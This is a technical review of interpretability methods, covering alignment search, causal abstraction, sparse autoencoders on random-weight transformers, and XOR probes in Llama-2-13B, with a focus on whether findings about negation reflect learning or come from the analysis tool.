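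| Run | *h₁* | *h₂* | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source: true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with *h₁* from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with *y₁* from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping *h₁* gives the wrong answer because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair (*h₁*, *h₂*) by 20 degrees separates the inputs. The first new coordinate, *y₁* = 0.94*h₁* + 0.34*h₂*, equals *x₁*, and the second equals *x₂*. Swapping *y₁* and rotating back gives the predicted answer.

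There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. Swapping *y₁* agrees with the algorithm for all 16, so its IIA is 100 per cent. Swapping *h₁* fails only on the pair in the table, so its IIA is 94 per cent. A swap that changed nothing would still score 75 per cent, because most of the predicted answers are "false". An IIA therefore means little unless we know what a useless alignment would score on the same task.

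### Negation and word relations in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, were the first to test for a negation algorithm by swapping activations without a fitted map, the method also used in the path patching of "not" in Llama. In their task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second. Their dataset, MoNLI (Monotonicity Natural Language Inference), has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the second sentence entails the first. The word "not" appears in 1,202 of the pairs.

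The algorithm they looked for computes the relation between the two nouns, stores it in a variable, and reverses it if "not" is present. Its answer is the exclusive or of whether the second noun is more general and whether the sentences contain "not".

Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer from Google. After training on SNLI, a standard set of inference examples, BERT classified 94.4 per cent of the MoNLI pairs without "not" correctly but only 2.2 per cent of those with it, so it answered almost as if the "not" weren't there. SNLI contains just 38 examples with a negation in both sentences. Adding a dataset with about 18,000 such examples hardly helped, though these may not require this kind of reasoning. The researchers then trained BERT further on some of the negated MoNLI pairs and tested it on others with different nouns. It got 90.0 per cent right and kept its accuracy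 on SNLI. A BERT that started from random weights and was trained only on the negated pairs reached 62.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50, while a pretrained one given the same pairs reached 96.7. Both had the same architecture, so the large difference came from the earlier training on text.

Every pair in this test was negated, so a model could achieve high accuracy by reversing all its answers, without applying "not". A baseline that ignores word order reached 95.5 per cent, but its accuracy on SNLI fell from 78.9 to 65.9. BERT's score on SNLI stayed stable, which suggests a more selective change.

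To look for the algorithm inside BERT, the researchers considered 36 locations (three tokens at each of 12 layers). After random trials, they chose the vector for the hypothesis noun at layer 3. They swapped this vector between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps, and used a simple search to find groups of examples within which every swap produced the output the algorithm predicted. The groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps had random effects on the output, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸.

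However, random effects are a weak baseline. Even an untrained network responds to swaps systematically, because similar inputs produce similar activations, so it could also contain groups that behave consistently. The largest group covers less than 4 per cent of the dataset and only 13 of its 69 more specific nouns. These numbers are consistent with the study's cautious conclusion that BERT "at least partially embeds" the algorithm, but they don't show how much of the match required training.

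### Letting a search find the alignment

The 2020 method could only swap whole vectors, and the researchers had to choose the location by trial and error. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, rotates the activations and swaps parts of them in the new coordinates. It keeps the network's weights fixed and finds the rotation automatically, by comparing the output after each swap with the algorithm's prediction and adjusting the rotation to increase agreement. The method therefore uses the algorithm's answers to decide which parts of the activation to swap.

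The first test was hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input consists of two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer of a small trained network, the search found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm that checks each pair separately. Alignments restricted to individual neurons reached at most 73 per cent. In BERT, after training on MoNLI, the search also found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm with one variable for the presence of "not" and another for the relation between the nouns. At layer 9, each variable took up 256 of the activation's 768 dimensions. At layer 7, the best score was 67 per cent.

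A second search split the part of BERT's activation aligned with the relation between the nouns into two parts that identified the nouns themselves, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. BERT seems to have stored the two nouns rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the equality network, with an IIA of about 50 per cent. So even a perfect IIA doesn't establish that a network represents the variable named in the algorithm.

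All these scores come from the examples used to fit the rotations, so they may overstate how well the alignments work on new examples. The comparison with single-neuron alignments is also doubtful for MoNLI. Its nine exhaustive-search scores are identical to those for the equality task, which looks like a copying error.

Geiger and colleagues tested untrained networks on hierarchical equality. In small networks, the search could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They concluded that the method cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. However, their result shows that restricting the map to a rotation isn't enough to prevent the method from finding structure in an untrained network if the layer is wide. They did not run this check on BERT.

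### Why any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends, as with sentences.
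- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. The last one excludes untrained networks that can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't imply that such networks will pass.

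The proof constructs a map that performs the algorithm's computation. Since no two inputs share an activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activation. It can also recode the activation so that each new coordinate identifies the input on its own. This is always possible because a coordinate can take uncountably many values, while the inputs are countable. One coordinate then serves as the algorithm's variable.

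Without a swap, the map recodes the activation and then restores it, so the network gives its usual correct answer. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can turn it back into any activation. The combination contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give that answer, and the map can output that activation. Infinitely many such activations exist, so each combination can have a different one, which keeps the map reversible.

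Suppose such a map is applied to MoNLI, with a negated pair as the base and an affirmative pair going from "pugs" to "dogs" as the source. The map identifies both pairs. Copying the source's relation into the negated base should give "neutral", the label for pairs without entailment, so the map selects an activation that leads to "neutral". The swap works as long as the network can output that label, regardless of how it would process "not".

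Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. They therefore tested maps that can be trained.

### Untrained networks that pass

They used a reversible neural network, whose layers can be undone exactly, as the flexible map. They compared it with rotations and with maps restricted to single neurons.

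The network for the hierarchical equality task had three layers of 16 neurons. In the trained network, alignments found with rotations were good in the first layer and much worse in the third, as in the 2023 study, while those found with the flexible map were nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the equality variables therefore depended on the map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable.

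In an untrained network, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80 per cent in the best of five runs. The researchers fitted the map on 1.28 million swaps and scored it on new ones, so memorising examples can't explain this result. The map must have learned something about comparing objects that carried over to new objects. Testing on randomly held-out examples is therefore not enough to show that the structure was in the network.

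But the flexible map didn't succeed with every algorithm. For one that stores the first object and does all the comparing at the end, the IIA stayed around 50 per cent even in the trained network. When the map had only 1,000 swaps to fit, it matched more than 99 per cent of them, but with the full 1.28 million it didn't get above 55 per cent. The theorem's claim about "any algorithm" therefore doesn't extend to every map that researchers can train.

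The second task, indirect object identification, used language models. For a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in one variable whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and then chooses the name that appears only once. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The flexible map achieved an IIA of 100 per cent in untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although these never learn the task. The largest model begins to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect IIA from the start of training. Rotations reached an almost perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy during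 training.

The main experiment used different sentences for fitting and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When the researchers tested on names that weren't used in fitting, even complex maps failed in the untrained 410-million-weight model. In the trained model, the flexible map still gave a perfect alignment and the rotation a reasonably good one. This is the best evidence in the study that training adds something the map can't supply on its own.

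A third task uses "and" and "or". The input has three pairs of objects, and *a*, *b* and *c* mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The network must compute "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)", which is equivalent to "*b* and (*a* or *c*)". Sutter and colleagues compared two algorithms, one for each formula. And-Or-And stores "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*" as intermediate variables, while And-Or stores "*b*" and "*a* or *c*".

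The two algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary input, but swaps can distinguish them. For example, if only *a* is true in the base and only *b* is true in the source, the correct answer is "false" for both. In And-Or, copying *b* from the source into the base makes both variables true, so the answer becomes "true". In And-Or-And, both stored variables are false in both inputs, so no swap between these inputs can produce "true".

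In a trained network with three layers of 24 neurons, And-Or fit better than And-Or-And when the maps were rotations, especially in the later layers, where the IIA of And-Or-And fell towards 50 per cent. With the flexible map, the difference disappeared. The question of which algorithm the network learned therefore has no definite answer until the researcher decides which maps to allow.

### What a test for negation would need

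The 2023 result on BERT used rotations, so the theorem doesn't undermine it directly. But the result doesn't show that BERT learned to represent negation, because nobody knows how much of the 100 per cent came from the search. To find out, researchers would need to fit rotations of the same size to an untrained BERT and test both versions on nouns left out of the fitting. Another useful comparison would be BERT before it trained on negated MoNLI pairs, when it got 2.2 per cent of them right. If the search found a working negation variable in that model, it would have found something the model doesn't use.

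That could easily happen even with a rotation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one direction that encodes the gender of a noun and another that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb. In an example with invented values, the gender value is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the number value is −0.5 for any singular noun. Positive number values lead to "are". A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, which are the sum and the difference of these values, apart from scale. For "man" the sum is −1.5 and the difference is −0.5. For "woman" the sum is 0.5. Copying that sum into the run on "man" and rotating back gives a gender value of 0 and a number value of 0.5, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap makes it look as if gender controls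 the verb.

The study also found such combinations in practice when it applied linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations to tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Negation seems prone to the same illusion. A direction that detects "not" appears early in trained models and may exist with random weights. Any model that can answer both "entails" and "neutral" is also likely to have a direction that moves its output from one to the other. A search could connect these two directions even in a model whose answers don't depend on "not". Comparison with an untrained network wouldn't catch every such case, because training may create both directions for unrelated purposes. A successful intervention is therefore evidence of learning only if the map is restricted and the result is compared with a random network, and even then it doesn't establish that the model uses the concept.

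The baseline also provides little evidence about whether a concept is built into the architecture, because it mainly measures the analysis tool, as it does for sparse autoencoders. An untrained network may score high because of the map, as the name experiment suggests, or low only because its later layers can't yet turn the variable into the right output.

Researchers disagree about how to justify a restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that later parts of a system can easily read linearly decodable information. It could give no example of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Sutter and colleagues count the circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models as a non-linear representation, whereas the other paper describes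 the same line of work as showing linear features with several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results on names intuitively more convincing, but say that they cannot justify this formally. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts maps further by allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector in its definition of a representation, so a map can't amplify a weak pattern into a strong signal. This could help with wide random networks, where a search has many weak patterns to choose from. It wouldn't rule out the gender example, because a rotation doesn't change lengths.

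Another approach is to keep an imperfect alignment and identify the inputs on which it works. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups according to whether swaps between them agree with the algorithm, then trains a classifier to predict the group of a new input. In one logical task, the alignment worked mostly when "*o₁* and *o₂*" was false, which reduced the computation to copying a third variable, *o₃*. It mostly failed when "*o₁* and *o₂*" was true and the full computation was needed. The average score alone would not have shown that the alignment captured only the easy case. Similarly, an alignment for MoNLI could work on affirmative sentences, where the relation between the nouns is already the answer, and fail on negated ones. The consistent groups from 2020 could be tested in the same way, by predicting which new sentences belong to them and repeating the procedure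 on an untrained BERT.

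## Sparse autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights

An alignment search can find logic in an untrained network partly because the researcher specifies which algorithm to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is given only activations, and the researcher examines afterwards what its latents respond to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A latent that is active on negated text therefore does not by itself show that the network learned negation.

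### How a latent gets its label

An SAE has two parts. The encoder gives each latent *j* a number *zⱼ*, which depends on how far the activation *x* points in that latent's own encoder direction, and sets almost all of these numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum,

*x* ≈ *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + … + *zₘdₘ* + *b*,

where *dⱼ* is the direction that latent *j* contributes and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both parts until the sum comes close to *x*. The SAEs that Heap and colleagues used have 64 latents for every dimension of the activation and keep only the 32 largest values of *z* each time.

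This procedure leaves the latents unlabeled. To label one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly. A language model uses these passages to write an explanation, such as "words that negate a statement". Researchers then score the explanation by how well it predicts when the latent is active. In the main scoring method of Heap and colleagues, called fuzzing, a language model is given passages with certain tokens marked. The marked tokens activate the latent in some passages but not in others, and the model uses the explanation to judge which passages are marked correctly. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

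The model that writes the explanations has already learned English, and its labels reflect that learning. One latent from an untrained network is active on the dollar sign. Its explanation describes the sign as a unit of currency used in prices and scores 0.937, although the network had no information about money. A latent that is active on the token "not" would presumably get an explanation about negation, regardless of what the network had learned.

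Explanations that look wrong can also score highly. The explanation for one latent from a random network, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946, but in the example passages the latent is active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and "Découvrir". Perhaps the judging model used the consistency of some marks and didn't need the explanation.

### Five versions of the same model

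Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions of each. Pythia's developers also released the models' weights from before training. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that represent the tokens.

| Version | Change | What remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | None | Everything | Nothing |
| Redrawn layers | Random numbers replace all weights except the embeddings, with the mean and variance of each original matrix | Architecture, scale of the weights, learned embeddings | Everything else the layers learned |
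| Redrawn throughout | Random numbers replace the embeddings too | Architecture, scale of the weights, one fixed vector per token | Learned layers and learned similarities between tokens |
| Step 0 | The weights are those from before training | Architecture, one fixed vector per token | Everything learned, including the scale of the weights |
| Fresh vectors | Every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector | All the learned layers | The identity of the tokens |

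Comparing the two redrawn versions shows what the learned embeddings contribute. Comparing "redrawn throughout" with step 0 shows the effect of scale, because training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern. On some measurements, the redrawn models were closer to the trained ones than step 0 was, especially in how strongly the latents of larger models were active. A researcher who used only step 0 could therefore mistake a difference in scale for evidence of learning. However, redrawing keeps the mean and variance of each matrix but loses any unusually large weights, which shuffling would keep.

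The version with fresh vectors is a control for the scoring method. Its activations don't depend on the text, apart from the position of each token, so its latents cannot match the text better than chance and should get low scores. This control can't show what a random network would do.

### Scores and token entropy

Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer of the smaller models, and at every second or fourth layer of the two largest. They scored 100 latents sampled from each SAE. Across model sizes, the scores for the trained and random versions were far closer to each other than to the scores for the version with fresh vectors.

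They suspected that these similar scores hid a difference in what the latents respond to, so they also measured token entropy. For the passages on which a latent is most active, let *pₜ* be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*,

which is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them.

The study plots its main results as curves, but it also gives exact values for randomly sampled latents from Pythia-6.9B, two at each of eight layers for every version. The table shows averages over these 16 latents per version. The entropy values appear to be rescaled, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

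| Version | Score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Redrawn layers | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Redrawn throughout | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fresh vectors | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Sixteen latents are a small sample, but their averages follow the pattern that Heap and colleagues describe for the full sample. The scores don't distinguish trained from random networks, but the entropy does, rising with depth in the trained model and staying low in the random ones. In the last two sampled layers, latents from the network with redrawn layers scored higher than those from the trained model, at 0.94 against 0.71. They scored higher because many of them are active on a single token, which makes them easier to describe, and not because the random network is richer.

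High entropy alone doesn't indicate a concept either, since the version with fresh vectors also has high entropy. The interesting latents have both high entropy and a good score, meaning they are active on many different tokens for a reason that can be stated in one sentence. One latent in layer 20 of the trained model is active on the beginnings of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its entropy is 0.639 and its score is 0.900. Among the sampled latents, 10 of the 16 from the trained model have an entropy above 0.2, and half of those score above 0.8. Only 3 of the 48 from random networks have an entropy above 0.2, with scores of 0.80, 0.66 and 0.62.

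The scores were still similar when the researchers trained the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size. One check, on the model with 1 billion weights, used SAEs with only two latents per dimension and at most four latents active at once. These SAEs reconstructed the activations noticeably worse but had similar interpretability scores. The score is therefore a poor measure of both how well an SAE describes a network and whether the network learned anything.

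### Why random networks produce readable latents

Random layers pass on the fixed token vectors in a form that an SAE can still use. The simplest case is a layer that only multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few items from a dictionary *D*, so that *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. The output is then

*Wx* = *W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*.

The same few entries of *z* are active as before. Only the dictionary has changed, from *D* to *WD*, and an SAE can learn either one equally well. At the input of a language model, *z* has one active entry, for the current token. The residual stream also helps the SAE, because it still contains the original token vector at the last layer.

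The equation doesn't hold exactly for real layers, because they are nonlinear. Heap and colleagues therefore ran a test with artificial data, using 512 known features in a space of 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. An SAE needed far fewer active latents to describe these inputs than to describe random vectors with the same mean and spread. They then passed both kinds of input through a small random MLP. Most of the difference disappeared, because an SAE could now describe the outputs from the random vectors with few latents too. So a random network may add sparse structure as well as preserve what is in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Readable labels, though, require consistent token vectors, because without them a latent's activity has no connection to the words in the text.

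### A detector for "not" and a latent for negation

An SAE trained on a random network could easily have a latent that is active on the token "not". None of the example latents in the study concerns negation, but the random networks have latents for other common words, such as "record" and "vegetables", with scores of 0.969 and 0.960. "Not" is more frequent than either, so a latent for it would lower the SAE's training loss more. Finding such a latent in a trained model is therefore no evidence that the model learned negation, even if the latent's label describes "not" as reversing the meaning of a sentence. This applies, for instance, to the early latent in Gemma-3-4B that mostly responds to the negation word itself.

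A latent that responds to "never", "without" and "un-" is much less likely to arise by chance than one that responds only to "not", because these tokens have unrelated vectors if the embeddings are random. Some latents from random networks are active on several tokens, but the combinations are arbitrary. One groups "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and another groups "audio" and "laid". They still score 0.915 and 0.978, because an explanation can simply list the words. A random network might group "not" with "fog" in this way, but it is very unlikely to group the negation words and leave out the rest. Where the tokenizer splits off "un", the same token can begin "unhappy" and "uncle", so a latent for the negative prefix also has to take the rest of the word into account. The latents that Tariq and colleagues reported in Gemma-2-27B, which respond to several negation words and to "un-",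 are therefore better evidence of learning than a detector for "not".

A latent for negation could depend on training only through the embeddings. Training tends to give words with similar uses similar vectors, so "not" and "never" may be close together before the first layer. A latent that covers both words could then still appear when researchers randomize only the layers' weights, but disappear when they randomize the embeddings too. Such a latent would come from the training data, but it wouldn't show that the layers compute anything about negation.

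Token entropy can't settle these cases by itself. A latent for "not" and "fog" has higher entropy than one for "not" alone, though it is no closer to a concept. And a latent that is active on "not" in "she is not here" but inactive on it in "not only" has an entropy of 0, although telling the two apart requires context. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly. A more specific test would check a latent labelled "negation" on negation words missing from the passages used to write the label, and on decoys such as "not only" and "uncle". Running the same search in the redrawn networks would show how often a latent passes by chance.

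### Earlier studies in which random weights did worse

Two earlier studies seem to contradict these results. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a version of it with random weights. Many latents from the random version responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find explanations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the data.

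The observations are compatible with those from Pythia. Both studies found readable latents for single tokens in random networks and found that the more complex latents came from training. Bricken and colleagues set the single-token latents aside and judged the others, whereas the Pythia study used an average score, which gives a latent for the full stop as much weight as one for an abstract idea.

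Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights did worse than SAEs trained on transformers that had learned from records of games. In chess, researchers know in advance which features they want, such as a knight on a particular square. Whether the knight is there depends on all the moves so far, so a latent that only recognises the current token cannot track it. An explanation written after looking at a latent can fit whatever the latent does, but a latent can match a chess feature chosen in advance only if the network has combined information from many tokens. For negation, the equivalent test would be to choose a property such as "this claim is inside the scope of a negation" before looking at any latents.

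In the revised version of their study, Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from ones with random weights. They criticize the use of the average score as evidence for this difference.

### Freezing the autoencoder instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model alone. They used the fully trained models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and asked how much the training of the SAE contributes. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

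- With a frozen decoder, the directions *dⱼ* stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns freely.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when a latent is active stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The next table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time. "Variance explained" measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. "Probing" is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single latent to detect a concept such as a text's sentiment, where chance is 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

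| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate such results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The best figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the best one for editing from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matches on everything. Across the models and layers they tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing.

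The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent has plenty of room to learn. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduced the probing score only slightly further, to 0.637, and the editing score to 0.681.

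For labels such as "negation", the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because the encoder determines which passages activate a latent. On a test similar to the one for Pythia, fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 on average and those with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore makes latents more readable. But a few latents with random encoder directions still picked out something that looked abstract, and Korznikov and colleagues list "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" among the concepts they found in the frozen SAEs. The model itself was trained, and if it places passages with similar meanings close together, even a random direction will sometimes pick out a meaningful group.

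Editing scores need particular caution because researchers often treat an intervention as stronger evidence than a label. The score is the average of how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an SAE that changes nothing would get about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had probing accuracy exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A latent that seems to control negation therefore needs to be compared with latents from a frozen SAE. Trained SAEs can do better in such a comparison, as they did in the test on a known mechanism that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes.

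These results don't directly show whether negation comes from the training data, because the language model had learned from text in every condition. If a frozen SAE found an abstract negation latent in Gemma, that would show only that the SAE didn't need to learn much to find it. The latent could still depend entirely on what Gemma learned. Separating the effects of SAE training from those of language model training would require applying both trained and frozen SAEs to both trained and random models, which neither study did.

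SAEs can also miss real features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, the type used on Pythia, recovered 43 per cent. The features the SAEs recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. If the same holds for language models, an SAE is likely to find a detector for a word as common as "not" but may overlook a rarer feature that also covers "without" and "un-". Failing to find an abstract negation latent would then be weak evidence that the model has none.

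## Combining "not" with unrelated features in Llama-2-13B

Researchers can also choose a feature in advance, as in the chess study, and check whether a probe can detect it. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks did this with the exclusive or (XOR) of the word "not" and the name "Alice", which he deliberately chose as a feature with no evident use to a language model. A model does need a different XOR to work out whether a negated sentence is true.

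Another researcher had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features even when there is no obvious reason for them to. Marks thought this very implausible and ran the experiment to refute it, but the results supported the suggestion.

### Alice, Bob and "not"

The statements came from two datasets that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built for *The Geometry of Truth*. One contains about 1,500 true and false statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and the other contains their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input then had three features: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

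He ran the inputs through Llama-2-13B and recorded the residual stream at layer 14, at the full stop that ends each statement. He trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the inputs and tested them on the rest. Probes for the XORs of these features were perfect or almost perfect.

The score to beat here is 75 per cent, not 50, because a linear probe can get most of the way without any XOR in the activations. Let *a* be 1 for "Alice" and 0 for "Bob", and let *n* be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. A probe that can read both features can compute the score *a* + *n* − 0.5, which is positive when at least one of them is present. That is an "or" probe, and it agrees with XOR in three cases out of four:

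| "Alice"? | "Not"? | XOR | "Or" probe | Probe correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | false | false | yes |
| yes | no | true | true | yes |
| no | yes | true | true | yes |
| yes | yes | false | true | no |

The four cases are equally frequent in Marks's data, so this probe scores 75 per cent. With unequal frequencies the baseline is higher, since a linear probe can get any three cases right and misclassify only the rarest. If the rarest case made up 10 per cent of the data, a probe could score 90 per cent without any XOR feature.

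Marks also removed the average difference between affirmative and negated statements by subtracting each group's mean activation. A linear probe then can't detect "not", so the "or" shortcut isn't available. Probes could still detect the XOR of "not" with "Alice" and the XOR of "not" with truth. He got similar results when he moved the names to the end of the statements, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

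Of these XORs, only the one between a statement's truth and the presence of "not" has an evident use. It gives the truth value of the underlying claim, which a model needs to track anyway. A model has no such reason to track the XOR of "Alice" and "not", or of "true" and "banana".

### Why this was surprising

A network with many features doesn't have enough dimensions to represent the XOR of every combination of them. Ten features have 1,013 XORs of two or more, and each further feature roughly doubles the number. In the discussion of the experiment, a reader used a theorem about matrices to show that representing all the XORs of *N* independent features linearly takes at least about 2^(*N*/2) dimensions. Llama-2-13B has 5,120, enough for at most 24 features. The model certainly represents more features than that, so the general claim can't hold for all combinations, though it could still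 hold for many pairs.

The result also seemed to conflict with how well probes usually work on new kinds of text. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature *a* on data in which another feature *b* is always absent. On these data, *a* and "*a* XOR *b*" are the same, so training can't distinguish them. If the activations vary equally along both directions, a standard probe gives them equal weight. Writing each feature as +1 or −1, the probe's score is *a* + (*a* XOR *b*), which is 2*a* when *b* is absent. When *b* is present, the two terms cancel and the score no longer depends on *a*. Any feature that is constant in the training data could make a probe fail in this way. But Marks's truth probe, trained only on statements that began with "Alice:", worked fine on those that began with "Bob:".

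A difference in strength can explain this. Let the variation along the XOR direction be *s* times the variation along the direction for *a*. In the simplest case, without noise, the probe weights each direction by its strength. Its score is then *a*(1 + *s*²) when *b* is absent and *a*(1 − *s*²) when *b* is present. With *s* = 0.5, the score drops from 1.25*a* to 0.75*a*, so the probe is less confident but still correct. Marks found some evidence of this difference. In his data, the direction of greatest variation tracked "not" and the third greatest tracked "Alice", but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

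### Shuffling the weights

The XOR of "Alice" and "not" might have been present by accident, since a deep network applies many nonlinear steps to its inputs and one of the resulting directions could happen to match it. Marks tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix along one dimension, so that a row such as (0.2, −1.5, 0.1) might become (−1.5, 0.1, 0.2). He preferred this to drawing new random weights because shuffling erases what the model learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights, including outliers such as the −1.5.

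Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", as expected given the fixed word vectors. But the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75 per cent accuracy, and the probe for truth failed.

The failure for truth is weak evidence about the architecture, because recognising that Calgary is in Canada takes knowledge of geography, which no random network has. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, got the same result with a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B. On statements about animals, four types of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 1.0 for the pretrained model. The test set contained only about 50 statements, so even 0.58 is within the range expected from guessing.

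The failure for "Alice" XOR "not" is more informative, because this feature requires no knowledge of the world. Both inputs were available in the shuffled network, and a single suitable nonlinear step could have combined them. This is therefore evidence against a strong architectural bias towards XOR, though it comes from one shuffled model.

It also has a flaw, which readers noticed because some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50 per cent. The dataset was balanced before Marks split it, so any imbalance in the training part produced the opposite imbalance in the test part. For example, if five of ten statements about India are true, and all five end up in the training part along with three false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth then gets both wrong. Pairing statements with their negations would have made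 this worse, since the two share a city, a country and a speaker but have opposite labels, both for truth and for "Alice" XOR "not".

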